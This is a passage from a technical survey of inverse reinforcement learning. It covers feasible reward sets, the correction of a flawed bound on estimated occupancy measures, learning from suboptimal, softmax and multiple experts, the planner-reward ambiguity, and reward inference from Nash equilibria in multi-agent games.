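for a habit of playing both actions equally. If λ is unknown but positive, the observer still learns that action 1 is better. If the habit is unknown, even this is lost. An expert with a reward of (0, 0) and a habit of (0.95, 0.05) behaves in the same way, and the captain might simply be used to sailing to B.

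### Finding a feasible reward

To make the set manageable, Çelikok and colleagues describe the reward by a parameter θ from a compact, convex set Θ. The feasible parameters are then the solutions of

min over θ, max over d, of ⟨d − dᴱ, r(dᴱ; θ)⟩

provided that some θ makes the expected behaviour an equilibrium. One can read this as a game between two players. The first picks parameters that make the expert look rational, and the second looks for the most profitable deviation under those parameters. At a feasible θ, the second player finds nothing.

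In *Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning*, Goktas, Greenwald and colleagues (2025) had formulated inverse game theory in this way and solved it by gradient descent ascent. In each iteration, the algorithm moves θ a small step in the direction that lowers the expression and d a small step in the direction that raises it, then returns either one to its permitted set if it has left. The algorithm's output is the average of the θ values from all iterations. Çelikok and colleagues apply the result to concave utilities and conclude that the algorithm finds a θ with exploitability at most ε in O(1/ε²) iterations, so halving ε takes about four times as many.

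The result requires the objective to be concave in d and convex in θ, and the rewards to be smooth, so that gradients don't change too abruptly. Concavity in d is automatic because the objective is linear in d. Convexity in θ holds whenever the reward is linear in θ, as it is for the agent with a known habit if θ consists of r and λ.

The short statement of the theorem by Goktas and colleagues puts the number of iterations at order 1/ε, but their text and detailed statement both give 1/ε². The faster rate belongs to refinements such as the extragradient method, which evaluates the gradient one step ahead before updating. The detailed statement also gives an explicit count, the diameter of the search space divided by ε², but this can't be right as it stands, so only the rate is usable. Measuring payoffs in cents instead of dollars multiplies the payoffs and the corresponding ε by 100, and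 the formula would then give one ten-thousandth as many iterations for the same problem.

If the reward is linear in θ and Θ is a polytope, the observer can solve a single linear programme instead of taking gradient steps. The duality argument for the occupancy form replaces the second player's search with a search for one function V, so the observer can choose θ and V together.

Neither method rules out the zero reward, a problem Goktas and colleagues also warn about, so Θ has to exclude it. Both methods assume the expert's occupancy measure is known.

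### A theorem about estimated occupancies

An observer with n recorded state-action pairs has only an estimate d̂ of the expert's occupancy measure dᴱ. Let R be the feasible set for dᴱ and R̂ the one for d̂. Theorem 14 in the first version of the paper by Çelikok and colleagues concerns how different these sets can be. It assumes that rewards are L-Lipschitz in the occupancy measure, meaning that if no entry of d changes by more than ε, no reward changes by more than Lε. According to the theorem, if no entry of d̂ is off by more than ε, the expert's behaviour is a 2Lε-equilibrium (its exploitability is at most 2Lε) under every reward in R̂, and so is the estimated behaviour under every reward in R.

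This would be a remarkably cheap guarantee. It depends only on the largest error and not on the total error.

The proof compares two exploitabilities for the same reward function:

φ(d̂; r) = max ⟨d, r(d̂)⟩ − ⟨d̂, r(d̂)⟩

φ(dᴱ; r) = max ⟨d, r(dᴱ)⟩ − ⟨dᴱ, r(dᴱ)⟩

In the first term on the right, only the reward differs between the two lines. Each entry of the reward changes by at most Lε and the weights d sum to one, so the term changes by at most Lε. The reward in the second term also changes by at most Lε, which brings the total to 2Lε. But the weights in the second term change too, from d̂ to dᴱ, and the proof omits this change.

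The two-action example shows that the omission matters. The reward (1, −1) doesn't depend on the occupancy measure, so L = 0. If the record contains only action 1, then d̂ = (1, 0) and the reward is in R̂. The theorem then implies that the expert's exploitability under this reward is zero, but the true value is 2p, as calculated earlier.

With p = 0.05 the discrepancy is only 0.1, but the theorem does not require an accurate estimate. If the expert always plays action 2 and the observer believes it always plays action 1, then ε is 1 and 2Lε is still zero, but the true exploitability is 2, the largest possible value. If the theorem were correct, demonstrations would be unnecessary for ordinary rewards.

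### Repairing the bound

A correct bound needs one more term. Let r be any reward in R̂, and take any attainable d. Then

⟨d − dᴱ, r(dᴱ)⟩ = ⟨d − dᴱ, r(dᴱ) − r(d̂)⟩ + ⟨d − d̂, r(d̂)⟩ + ⟨d̂ − dᴱ, r(d̂)⟩

This is an identity, and each part on the right has a simple limit:

1. In the first part, no entry of r(dᴱ) − r(d̂) exceeds L times the largest error, and the absolute entries of d − dᴱ sum to at most 2. So this part is at most 2L times the largest error.
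2. The middle part is at most zero, because r is in R̂ and no deviation from d̂ pays.
3. The last part is the change in the weights. Since d̂ and dᴱ both sum to one, the estimate moves half the total error from some pairs to others, and each unit moved changes the sum by at most the range of r(d̂), its largest entry minus its smallest.

Taking the maximum over d gives

φ(dᴱ; r) ≤ 2L · (largest error) + (reward range) · (half the total error)

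Swapping dᴱ and d̂ gives the same bound for the estimated behaviour under rewards in R. In the counterexample, L is 0, the range is 2 and the total error is 2p, so the bound is 2p, which equals the true value.

The first term can't be improved either. An agent with the utility −½[(d₁ − 0.95)² + (d₂ − 0.05)²] does best by playing action 2 5% of the time. Its reward for each action is the target probability minus the current one, so L = 1. At the target both rewards are zero, and the second term of the bound vanishes. If the observer estimates (1, 0), the largest error is 0.05 and the bound is 0.1. The rewards at (1, 0) are −0.05 and 0.05, so switching from action 1 to action 2 gains 0.1, which again equals the bound.

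A bound with both terms already existed. Ramponi, He and colleagues (2023), in *On Imitation in Mean-field Games*, study a learner that imitates a crowd in equilibrium. They show that if the crowd doesn't affect the transition model, as in concave-utility problems, the exploitability of the learned policy over H steps is at most

(2L + r_max) · H · (total error),

where the total error is the largest one at any step, r_max is the largest absolute reward, and L measures changes in the reward relative to the total error in the crowd's distribution. With one step, L = 0 and r_max = 1, this is again 2p in the two-action example.

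*Population-Aware Imitation Learning in Mean-field Games with Common Noise* (Lambrecht and Laurière, 2026) extends the result to crowds hit by random shocks, and its bound also keeps the r_max term. The paper separates two cases that help explain where the two terms come from. If one agent uses the learned policy while everyone else follows the expert, the rewards don't change, so the agent's loss comes only from its changed weights, and the bound doesn't involve L. If the whole crowd adopts the learned policy, the rewards change too. In a concave-utility problem the agent is its own crowd, so its weights and rewards always change together.

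### More samples

The extra term changes how the required sample size grows. Suppose L = 1, rewards lie between −1 and 1, there are 50 state-action pairs, the target exploitability is 0.1 and δ = 0.05. The original theorem requires the largest error to be at most 0.05, and 1,521 draws from the expert's occupancy measure are enough. The repaired bound also depends on the total error. If δ is split equally between Hoeffding's inequality for the largest error and Weissman's bound for the total error, about 16,500 draws are enough.

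| | Original theorem | Repaired bound |
|---|---|---|
| 50 pairs, L = 1 | 1,521 | about 16,500 |
| 500 pairs, L = 1 | 1,981 | about 96,500 |
| 50 pairs, L = 0 | 0 | 7,531 |

With ten times as many pairs, the original requirement rises by less than a third, while the repaired one grows nearly sixfold. When the number of pairs is very large, the repaired requirement grows in proportion to it. The last row covers ordinary rewards, where the repaired bound agrees with the earlier result that normalised exploitability is accurate to within the total error.

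The repaired bound also requires an estimate that sums to one, which excludes the paper's own rule for filling in unseen pairs.

Çelikok and colleagues removed the theorem from the later version of their paper. They note there that an estimated policy close to the true one doesn't guarantee similar reward sets, and add that "with no further assumptions, proving any such result is difficult". The repaired bound shows that a Lipschitz condition and a limit on the range of rewards are enough to bound exploitability, but whether these assumptions hold depends on the utility.

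### When the gradient has no limit

They fail for the agent with a habit. Its reward contains −λ ln d(s, a), whose slope, −λ/d(s, a), grows without limit in magnitude as the occupancy approaches zero, so no single L works for all occupancy measures. In the two-action example, estimating 0.025 instead of 0.05 for action 2 raises its reward by λ ln 2, or 0.47, which is about 19 times the error. Estimating 0.00025 instead of 0.0005 raises it by the same amount, which is nearly 1,900 times the error.

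If action 2 never appears in the demonstrations, the estimated reward for playing it is infinite. With λ fixed, no finite r makes the estimated behaviour an equilibrium, so the estimated feasible set is empty. In the ordinary case, a missing action makes the estimated set too large instead.

Replacing the zeros for unseen actions with small positive numbers ruins an ordinary feasible set, but it improves the estimate here, because an agent penalized for diverging from its habit plays every action the habit includes. After 20 recordings of action 1, adding half an observation to each action gives an estimated r₁ − r₂ of 2.5, when the true difference is 2.

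The first version of the paper discusses divergence terms together with two conditions from the reinforcement learning literature, ergodicity and concentrability. Ergodicity requires every policy to keep visiting every state, which keeps state occupancies away from zero. This is enough for the explorer, whose utility depends only on states, but not for a divergence over state-action pairs, because a policy can keep visiting a state without ever playing one of its actions. Concentrability in its usual form limits how large the ratio d/b can become, but the gradient is unbounded as the ratio approaches zero. A sufficient condition is a positive lower bound c on every occupancy that appears in the utility, for both the expert and the estimate, which gives L = λ/c.

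Even then, L can be large. If an explorer starts in each of ten states with equal probability and γ = 0.9, the first step alone guarantees each state an occupancy of at least 0.01, so L can be as high as 100. To keep the first term of the repaired bound below 0.1, the largest error must be at most 0.0005, which takes about 12 million draws by Hoeffding's inequality.

Part of the difficulty comes from measuring error by exploitability instead of utility. Under the utility with a habit, an agent that always plays action 1 has infinite exploitability, because the gain per unit of action 2 is unbounded as the amount of action 2 approaches zero. That gain per unit falls as soon as the agent starts playing action 2, so the agent's utility is 0.529 against a maximum of 0.564, a shortfall of only 0.035. The agent with a 5% target has an exploitability of 0.1 at (1, 0) but a shortfall of only 0.0025.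 If the form of F is known, an observer could therefore grade each candidate by the shortfall max F(d) − F(dᴱ), which stays finite for divergence terms as long as the habit gives every pair a positive occupancy.

### Similar in what sense

In the repaired theorem, two feasible sets are similar if the behaviour behind each is nearly an equilibrium under the rewards of the other. Sets that are close in Hausdorff distance are similar in this sense. If each reward in R̂ differs from some reward in R by at most x in every entry, the expert's exploitability under any reward in R̂ is at most 2x. The converse fails in the two-action example, where the diagonal and the triangle are similar to within 2p but are a Hausdorff distance of 1 apart.

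The comparison also depends more on the two occupancy measures than on the sets. Both statements remain true even if an observer discards every reward in R̂ except the zero reward, because the test of d̂ uses only R. An estimated set can therefore pass without containing anything close to the expert's true goal.

These limits also apply to ordinary exploitability, but occupancy-dependent rewards add another. A change in the environment usually changes the agent's occupancy measure, and the demonstrations do not determine the rewards at the new one. Three of the goals considered so far explain an expert who plays action 2 exactly 5% of the time: the reward (1, −1) with a penalty for leaving a habit, the wish to play action 2 at that rate, and indifference between the actions. Each has an exploitability of zero. Adding a penalty of 0.5 to action 1 raises the use of action 2 to about 10% for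 the agent with the habit, 30% for the agent with the target rate, and 100% for the indifferent agent.

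## Experts who are suboptimal or choose with noise

An expert with a concave utility still optimises its own objective, but many real experts fall short of any optimum because they slip, misjudge or lack skill. In the two-action example, suppose the true reward is (1, −1) and the expert always intends to play action 1 but plays action 2 by mistake 5% of the time. The feasible set for this behaviour is the diagonal, which is at a distance of 1 from the true reward.

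More data makes the observer more likely to exclude the true reward. If the record contains no slips, the estimated set is the triangle, which includes the true reward, but the chance of such a record falls from 36% after 20 actions to 0.6% after 100. With unlimited data, the observer is certain to exclude the true reward. The (ε, δ) guarantees still hold, but they bound the estimate's distance from a set that doesn't contain the true reward.

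Accepting every reward with an exploitability of up to 0.1 would include the true reward again, as in the graded approach of reward compatibility. But the observer can't determine the 0.1 threshold from the demonstrations, and has to know separately how good the expert is.

### Weaker experts alongside an optimal one

Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024) study inverse reinforcement learning from experts of differing skill, as when a racing team observes test drivers and beginners as well as its best professional. Their paper, *Sub-optimal Experts mitigate Ambiguity in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, is the published version of *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*. It assumes that one expert is exactly optimal and that the observer knows, for each weaker expert i, a limit ξᵢ on how far that expert's value falls below the optimal expert's in any state. Rewards lie between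 0 and 1.

Each time a weaker expert plays an action that the optimal expert never plays, it loses the penalty ζ(s, a) from the explicit formula for feasible rewards. These losses add up to its shortfall, so for every starting state s′ the penalties must satisfy

Σ nᵢ(s) πᵢ(a | s) ζ(s, a) ≤ ξᵢ,

where the sum covers all states and the actions that the optimal expert never plays, and nᵢ(s) is the expected discounted number of visits that expert i makes to s after starting in s′. The constraints are linear in ζ and leave V free. A weaker expert who behaves exactly like the optimal one adds no constraint.

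An expert who starts in s visits it at least once, so ζ(s, a) can be at most ξᵢ/πᵢ(a | s). If a test driver brakes late at a corner 10% of the time and loses at most 0.05 overall, braking late there loses at most 0.5.

In the paper's example, two actions lead to the same next state. The optimal expert plays action 1 and the weaker one plays action 2, so the feasible rewards satisfy 0 ≤ r₁ − r₂ ≤ ξ. Without the weaker expert, the feasible rewards fill half of the unit square. A limit of ξ = 0.5 removes a quarter of that half, and ξ = 0.1 removes 81% of it. The zero reward always remains because it makes every expert optimal. To exclude it, the observer needs to know that some expert is worse by at least some positive amount, a case that Poiani and colleagues also cover.

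Useful limits on a weaker expert's performance gap are hard to obtain without knowing the reward. Poiani and colleagues give a formula for the limit when the expert plans with the wrong discount factor. If the correct factor is 0.9 and the expert uses 0.8, the limit is 10, the largest gap possible, so it excludes nothing.

For an expert whose action probabilities differ from the optimal ones by a total of at most x in each state, the paper limits the loss in value to x/(1 − γ), which is too small. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the optimal expert stays in a state with a reward of 1 per step. A weaker expert leaves with probability 0.1 at each step, for a state with no reward and no way back. Here x is 0.2, so the formula gives 2, but the value falls from 10 to about 5.3, a loss of about 4.7. The limit x/(2(1 − γ)²) is always valid, but here it equals 10, about twice the actual loss. A limit that is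 too small can exclude the true reward, which the limits were meant to prevent.

Poiani and colleagues also analyse uniform sampling with a generative model, where each query returns a next state and one action from every expert. Let π_min be the smallest positive probability with which any weaker expert plays an action, and let q be the largest ξᵢ divided by π_min. If q is at most 1, the number of queries needed for a Hausdorff distance of ε is of order

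max { q²S log(1/δ) / (π_min ε²), SA(S + log(1/δ)) / ((1 − γ)²ε²) },

ignoring logarithmic factors. Uniform sampling is then minimax optimal, meaning that no algorithm has a better worst case. The second term is the cost of learning from the optimal expert alone, so weaker experts shrink the set without making it cheaper to estimate.

With 20 states, 5 actions, γ = 0.9, δ = 0.01, π_min = 0.1 and ξ = 0.05, the first term is about 230/ε² and the second about 246,000/ε². The additional experts then add almost nothing to the number of samples needed. If ξ is 0.5, q rises to 5 and the upper bound becomes 25 times as large. The lower bound doesn't rise with it, and Poiani and colleagues leave open the gap between the two bounds.

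### Imperfect demonstrators only

The 2026 paper by Kim and colleagues, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, drops the optimal expert. The observer declares a limit εₖ on the exploitability of each demonstrator k, and keeps the rewards under which every demonstrator stays within its limit. By the duality argument for the occupancy form, a reward r belongs to this set if and only if a single function V satisfies the inequalities from that argument and also

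(1 − γ) E[V(S₀)] − ⟨dₖ, r⟩ ≤ εₖ for every k,

where dₖ is the demonstrator's occupancy measure. These conditions are linear, so a linear programme can search the set.

A new demonstrator can only shrink the set, and must do so if it visits new state-action pairs and the limit on its suboptimality is low enough. Suppose the earlier demonstrators visited m state-action pairs between them. They are optimal under a reward of 1/m on each of these pairs and zero on all others, so this reward is in the set. A new demonstrator who spends a fraction α of its discounted time on other pairs falls short of optimal by α/m, so a limit below α/m excludes the reward. For m = 50 and α = 0.2, the limit has to be below 0.004. This threshold is small because rewards in the paper are non-negative and sum to one.

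The main assumption is that the limits are high enough to keep every reward the observer wants to recover. Under this assumption, the paper bounds the exploitability of the unobserved optimal policy, whose occupancy measure is d*, for every reward in the set.

The first bound is ‖d − d*‖ + ε, where d and ε can be the values for any one demonstrator or weighted averages over several. It is small only if the demonstrators behave nearly optimally. Because rewards lie between 0 and 1, the bound still holds if its first term is halved.

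The second bound can be small even if every demonstrator is poor. Suppose d* is exploitable by more than x under a wrong reward r̃, but is optimal under another reward r′ for which some demonstrator k's shortfall is within x of its limit εₖ. If k trails d* by more under r̃ than under r′, it trails d* by more than εₖ − x under r̃. Since d* itself falls short by more than x under r̃, k's total shortfall exceeds εₖ, and r̃ is excluded. If these conditions hold for every reward that makes d* exploitable by more than x, the set contains no such reward.

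So the limits must be nearly exact, and under every wrong reward some demonstrator must do worse than d*. The second requirement can fail even when the limits are exact. Suppose an agent faces one of two choices with equal probability, each between a right and a wrong action, and the true reward is 1/2 for each right action. One demonstrator gets only the first choice right and the other only the second. Each earns 1/4 on average out of a possible 1/2, so both have a limit of 1/4. If we reverse the reward and give 1/2 to each wrong action, both demonstrators still earn 1/4 out of a possible 1/2. The reversed reward is therefore in the set, although its optimal policy is the worst policy under the true reward.

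In the experiments, an agent crosses a 20-by-20 grid with 20 shortcut portals. The demonstrators know only some of the portals and otherwise follow the best route without them. From the feasible set, the method picks the reward that maximises the average demonstrator's lead over a poor baseline policy. The table gives the exploitability of the optimal policy under the recovered reward, averaged over 20 maps.

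| What the demonstrators know | Method | 1 demonstrator | 20 demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| The k-th knows k portals | Set with limits | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| Each knows one portal | Set with limits | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

In the first case the twentieth demonstrator is optimal, but in the second none is close to optimal. The maximum-entropy method hardly improves in the second case because it tends to give higher rewards to whatever the demonstrators do often, including their shared mistakes.

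All limits in this experiment are 0.1. A policy's exploitability can't exceed the largest entry of a non-negative reward. So if the experiment scales rewards as the theory does, any reward with no entry above 0.1 is in the set, whatever the demonstrators do. The selection rule must therefore explain part of the success.

Kim and colleagues also trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to score solutions to arithmetic tasks that require calls to five tools. Each demonstrator could use only one tool correctly. The model scored the correct solution higher than a slightly flawed one in 64% of cases with one demonstrator and 75% with five. The maximum-entropy method averaged 32%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

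### Experts with softmax noise

Instead of limiting the size of the expert's mistakes, an observer can assume a form for them. A softmax expert plays every action, with probabilities that grow exponentially with value:

π(a | s) = exp([Q(s, a) − V(s)] / λ)

The temperature λ > 0 sets the amount of noise. This policy is optimal for an agent whose reward in each state is increased by λ times the entropy of its action choice. Q and V include the future entropy bonuses, and V(s) = λ log Σₐ exp(Q(s, a)/λ).

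Taking logarithms gives λ log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s). Substituting the definition of Q and rearranging, we get

r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′), summed over s′.

The log-probability replaces the penalty on unplayed actions in the formula for optimal experts, and the remaining terms are shaping terms. Cao and colleagues prove that any function V gives a feasible reward, as in that formula, so choosing a feasible reward amounts to choosing V.

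The choice V = 0 gives r = λ log π. An expert with this reward has values of zero in every environment, so it needs no foresight and behaves the same way everywhere. Like the reward of 0 for the expert's actions and −1 for all others, this reward contains no more information than the policy. Cao and colleagues point out that many maximum-entropy methods implicitly model the expert as short-sighted in this way.

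For a given V and a known transition model, an error in the policy changes the reward by λ |log π̂(a | s) − log π(a | s)|. This change is continuous as long as both probabilities are positive, so a small error in an action's probability no longer makes the set jump. But the size of the change depends on the relative error in that probability. After n visits to a state, the observed frequency of an action with probability p has a relative standard error of √((1 − p)/(np)). For p = 0.01, reducing this to 10% takes 9,900 visits, about 33 times as many as it takes to see the action at least once with probability 0.95. The reward is then typically off by about 0.1λ.

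If an action never appears in the demonstrations, its estimated reward is minus infinity. The observer can avoid this by replacing the zero frequency with a small positive number, but that number then determines the estimate.

Restricting the form of the reward avoids infinite estimates. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider rewards that are weighted sums of known features, with a limit on the weights. If there are finitely many actions, every action's probability then stays above a positive minimum. Their method finds the weights that minimise the best achievable return, including the entropy bonus, minus the expert's observed return. This is a convex problem.

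Error here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the expert's trajectories and those of the recovered policy. With n trajectories, the excess over the smallest divergence that any reward of this form achieves shrinks like 1/n, whereas earlier guarantees for excess risk shrank like 1/√n. Reducing the bound to a tenth therefore takes ten times as many trajectories rather than a hundred times as many. The result holds even if the expert doesn't visit every state and no reward in the class explains the expert. Errors in the weights count only to the extent that they affect behaviour, so any combination of features that works like shaping stays undetermined.

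### Learning from several environments

A second environment can determine V. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that behaviour can't distinguish the original reward from a new one if shaping with some potential in each environment produces that same new reward in both. Constant potentials with suitable values always do this. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that two softmax experts determine their shared reward up to a constant exactly when only constant potentials do this. Equivalently, the combined matrix [M₁, M₂] has rank 2S − 1, where M₁ and M₂ turn a potential into its shaping terms in the first and second environments.

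The two-state example with γ = 0.9 meets this condition if the observer also sees the expert after "go" and "stay" swap their effects. Let V be the potential before the swap and W the one after it. The shaping terms for "go", "stay" and s1 agree if

V(s0) − 0.9 V(s1) = 0.1 W(s0)

0.1 V(s0) = W(s0) − 0.9 W(s1)

0.1 V(s1) = 0.1 W(s1)

The only solutions have all four values equal, so only a constant remains undetermined.

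With finite data, the rank condition is not enough to rule out a badly wrong reward. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour showed this in 2024 with an example that has two states, two actions and one expert in each of two environments. The true reward is 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 0. In the first environment, the actions have no effect on the next state, so the expert chooses at random. In the second, one action in state 0 changes the next-state probabilities by β. The rank condition holds for every β > 0, but the reversed reward, which is −1 in state 1, fits the first expert perfectly and the second with an error that vanishes as β approaches zero.

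In a third environment, the agent can remain in state 0 or move permanently to state 1. Planning there with the reversed reward loses 4.81 in total return, including the entropy bonus. The printed definition of this environment has state 1 where it should have state 0, but 4.81 is correct for the version described here.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore replace the yes-or-no condition with an angle. The shaping terms possible in each environment form a subspace. Any two such subspaces share the constant rewards, so the smallest angle between them is zero. The second-smallest, θ, measures how well the two environments separate all other rewards. If both experts are within ε̂ of optimal under the estimated reward, an agent that plans with it in any new environment loses at most

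ε̂ / (ησ sin²(θ/2)),

where η and σ depend on the form of the bonus and the size of the problem. When θ is small, halving it makes the bound about four times as large.

The constants are very large. For two states, two actions, γ = 0.9, λ = 1, a uniform starting state and rewards whose absolute values sum to at most 1, the published bound exceeds 10¹⁸ ε̂ even at the best angle. Replacing the usual entropy with Tsallis entropy lowers it to about 2 × 10¹² ε̂. Since the number of demonstrations needed grows like 1/ε̂², neither bound gives a usable sample size.

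A reward learned from a single expert still transfers to similar environments, but even when ε̂ = 0, the bound on the loss grows with the squared sine of the largest angle between the old and new environments.

The experiments support the claim that the angle between environments affects how well a reward transfers. In a gridworld, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour recovered a reward from two experts, one facing a north wind and the other an east wind. Stronger winds increased the angle, and the reward then transferred better to a south wind and to a windless grid with rearranged actions.

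### Separating reward from rationality

Every method so far assumes something about how experts turn rewards into actions. Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call this step the planner, a function p that takes a reward and returns a policy. A pair (p, R) explains a policy π if p(R) = π. Their first theorem states that every reward can explain every policy with a suitable planner, and the proof uses one that ignores the reward and always returns π. More demonstrations can't rule out any reward, because the theorem assumes the observer knows π perfectly.

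A natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Mindermann and Armstrong measure complexity by the length of the shortest program that outputs the pair, and consider three degenerate pairs:

- a planner that always returns π, with the zero reward;
- a planner that maximises immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for the expert's actions and 0 for all others;
- a planner that minimises immediate reward, with the negative of that reward.

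Any pair that explains π can be used to compute π, so the shortest program for π is at most slightly longer than the shortest program for such a pair. Each degenerate pair can be written by adding a few instructions to a program for π. In any reasonable programming language, all three degenerate pairs are therefore almost as simple as the simplest pair that explains π. Reversing both parts of the true pair gives (−p, −R), which produces the same behaviour and is about as simple as the true pair.

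Mindermann and Armstrong only conjecture that the true pair is much more complex than the degenerate ones. They argue that the true pair must specify every human bias in detail, such as how strongly an irrelevant number affects the price someone will pay for wine or for chocolate. They add that people disagree about what is rational, and that nobody has found a simple rule for separating goals from biases.

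These arguments show that the true pair is complex, but human behaviour is complex too. The shortest program that produces it might simulate a person's actual goals and biases. The degenerate pairs would then contain that program plus a few extra instructions, so the true pair would be slightly simpler and Occam's razor would favour it. But someone would still have to decide which parts of the program are goals and which are biases, and a program can predict behaviour without that distinction. The simulation argument also does little to rule out the reversed pair, which may be shorter or longer than the true pair depending on the programming language.

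The argument no longer applies if we assume that the expert is exactly optimal, because this fixes the planner as one that maximises reward. The softmax assumption also fixes the planner, but only if λ is positive, because with a negative λ and the sign of V reversed, the softmax formula returns −r. Poiani and colleagues fix the planner for one expert and assume a limit on the losses of the others.

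The limits used by Kim and colleagues only partly overcome the argument. If they are as large as the greatest possible exploitability, every reward is feasible, as in Mindermann and Armstrong's theorem. With smaller limits, a reversed reward can still be feasible, as in the example with two choices.

Data can sometimes refute such an assumption. With 100 states and 4 actions, softmax experts in two environments supply 600 independent numbers, more than the reward's 399 unknowns (not counting the constant), so there may be no reward that fits. If none does, the experts don't share a reward or don't choose by softmax. But a good fit doesn't rule out the reversed pair, which makes the same predictions in every environment.

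Assuming the wrong planner can distort the reward estimate, because systematic mistakes look like preferences under a softmax model. But a known bias can be informative. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person walks away from a hole whatever the rewards nearby, while an optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so only the optimist's path shows which reward is larger.

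The planner can also be learned, as Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) explore in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. Mindermann and Armstrong describe two ways to make this possible. The observer can assume that the planner is close to softmax, or train it on tasks where the reward is known. Known rewards rule out the reversed pair because the observer can see whether the agent pursues reward or avoids it. The observer must then assume that the agent plans the same way when the reward is unknown.

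## Rewards inferred from an equilibrium among several agents

In the mean-field games above, no single agent could affect the crowd. When only a few agents share an environment, each one's best policy depends on what the others do. The standard model is the Markov game. In each state, each agent chooses an action at the same time as the others, and the joint action a = (a¹, a², …) determines the probabilities of the next state. Each agent i has its own reward function Rⁱ(s, a) that depends on everyone's actions.

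Usually no joint policy is best for every agent, so Nash equilibrium replaces optimality. A joint policy is a Nash equilibrium if no agent can increase its value in any state by changing its own policy while the others keep theirs. *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Freihaut and Ramponi, 2025) defines the feasible reward set as all joint rewards (one reward function per agent) under which the observed joint policy is a Nash equilibrium.

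If the other agents' policies are fixed, agent i faces an ordinary decision process. In a pure equilibrium, where each agent always plays the same action in a given state, the explicit formula for one expert therefore carries over. For joint actions in which everyone except possibly i plays their equilibrium action,

Rⁱ(s, a) = −ζⁱ(s, aⁱ) + Vⁱ(s) − γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) Vⁱ(s′), summed over s′,

where ζⁱ is nonnegative, and zero if i also plays its equilibrium action. For all other joint actions, Rⁱ can be anything, because no agent can reach them by deviating alone. The lemma in the paper applies the formula without the penalty to these joint actions too, which wrongly fixes their rewards, but the paper's own example correctly leaves them free.

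Most of the reward's entries are therefore unrestricted. With two agents, 100 states and four actions per agent, the equilibrium restricts only 400 of the 1,600 entries in an agent's reward. With five agents, it restricts 400 of 102,400.

The feasible reward set is much smaller if the agents are a team with one shared reward. *Symmetry-Guided Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) requires the joint policy to be optimal for the whole team, which gives the single-agent formula with joint actions in place of individual actions. The observed joint action must be at least as good as every alternative, including those in which several agents change their actions at once.

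### The Nash gap

All optimal policies of a single agent have the same value, but equilibria of a game can have different values. Suppose two hunters each choose stag or hare. They earn 3 each if both choose stag, 1 each if both choose hare, and nothing if their choices differ. Both (Stag, Stag) and (Hare, Hare) are Nash equilibria. Suppose an observer of (Stag, Stag) recovers these payoffs exactly and then computes (Hare, Hare). The loss measured by comparing values is 2 per hunter, although neither hunter could gain by deviating alone.

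Players' strategies can also earn the same values as an equilibrium without being one. In rock-paper-scissors, two players who always choose rock earn zero on average, as they would in equilibrium, but either could win every round by switching to paper.

Freihaut and Ramponi therefore use the Nash gap, the largest amount that any agent could gain by deviating alone:

E(π̂) = max over i, max over πⁱ, of Vⁱ(πⁱ, π̂⁻ⁱ) − Vⁱ(π̂)

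Here π̂⁻ⁱ is the policy of every agent except i. The gap is exploitability for several agents, and it is zero exactly at a Nash equilibrium, such as (Hare, Hare). It is 1 for the two players who always choose rock.

The (ε, δ) criterion is two-sided, like the Hausdorff distance. It requires that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every true reward has a counterpart in the estimated set whose equilibrium π̂ has a Nash gap of at most ε in the true game, and every estimated reward has such a counterpart in the true set.

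A lemma bounds this gap in terms of estimation errors, using the same split into three brackets as the bound on planning loss. The middle bracket is at most zero because no agent can gain by deviating from π̂ in the estimated game. Each of the other two is the difference between a joint policy's values in the true and estimated games. If every estimated reward is within x of the true one, and errors in the transition model change the discounted value of the next state by at most y, each of these two brackets is at most (x + y)/(1 − γ). The Nash gap is therefore at most 2(x + y)/(1 − γ).

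### Samples for every joint action

For uniform sampling with a generative model, this leads to a sample bound of order

γ²R²S · A₁A₂⋯ / ((1 − γ)⁴ε²),

where rewards lie between −R and R and Aᵢ is the number of actions of agent i. The bound contains the product of the action counts because the learner samples every joint action in every state.

The table shows the effect for 20 states, five actions per agent, rewards between −1 and 1, γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.05. The target ε is 1, a tenth of the largest possible return. The sample sizes follow from the accuracy condition in the paper's proof.

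| Agents | Combinations of state and joint action | Samples | Combinations that affect the feasible set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 2.0 × 10¹⁰ | 100 |
| 2 | 500 | 1.0 × 10¹¹ | 180 |
| 5 | 62,500 | 1.4 × 10¹³ | 420 |
| 10 | 195 million | 5.1 × 10¹⁶ | 820 |

The last column shows that estimation can avoid the product of the agents' action counts when the equilibrium is pure and the aim is only to estimate the feasible set. The set depends on the transition model only at the equilibrium joint action and at joint actions where one agent deviates from it, so the number of relevant combinations grows with the sum of the action counts. The other joint actions matter later if someone uses a recovered reward to compute new equilibria. *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games* (2026) studies the best possible rates for estimating sets of this kind.

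Meeting the criterion takes far less data than any of these figures, because the criterion has the same weakness as planning loss. If every agent gets 0 for its observed action and −1 for any other, the only equilibrium is the observed one. In the other direction, a reward of zero everywhere makes every Nash gap zero. With 20 states, 20 observations of the joint action, one per state, are therefore enough to satisfy the criterion exactly.

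The proof is meant to guarantee a small error in each entry of the reward, which is a stronger result. But like the 2021 proof by Metelli and colleagues, it doesn't cover all rewards at once. Doing so would multiply the bound by roughly another factor of S.

### What one equilibrium of the stag hunt reveals

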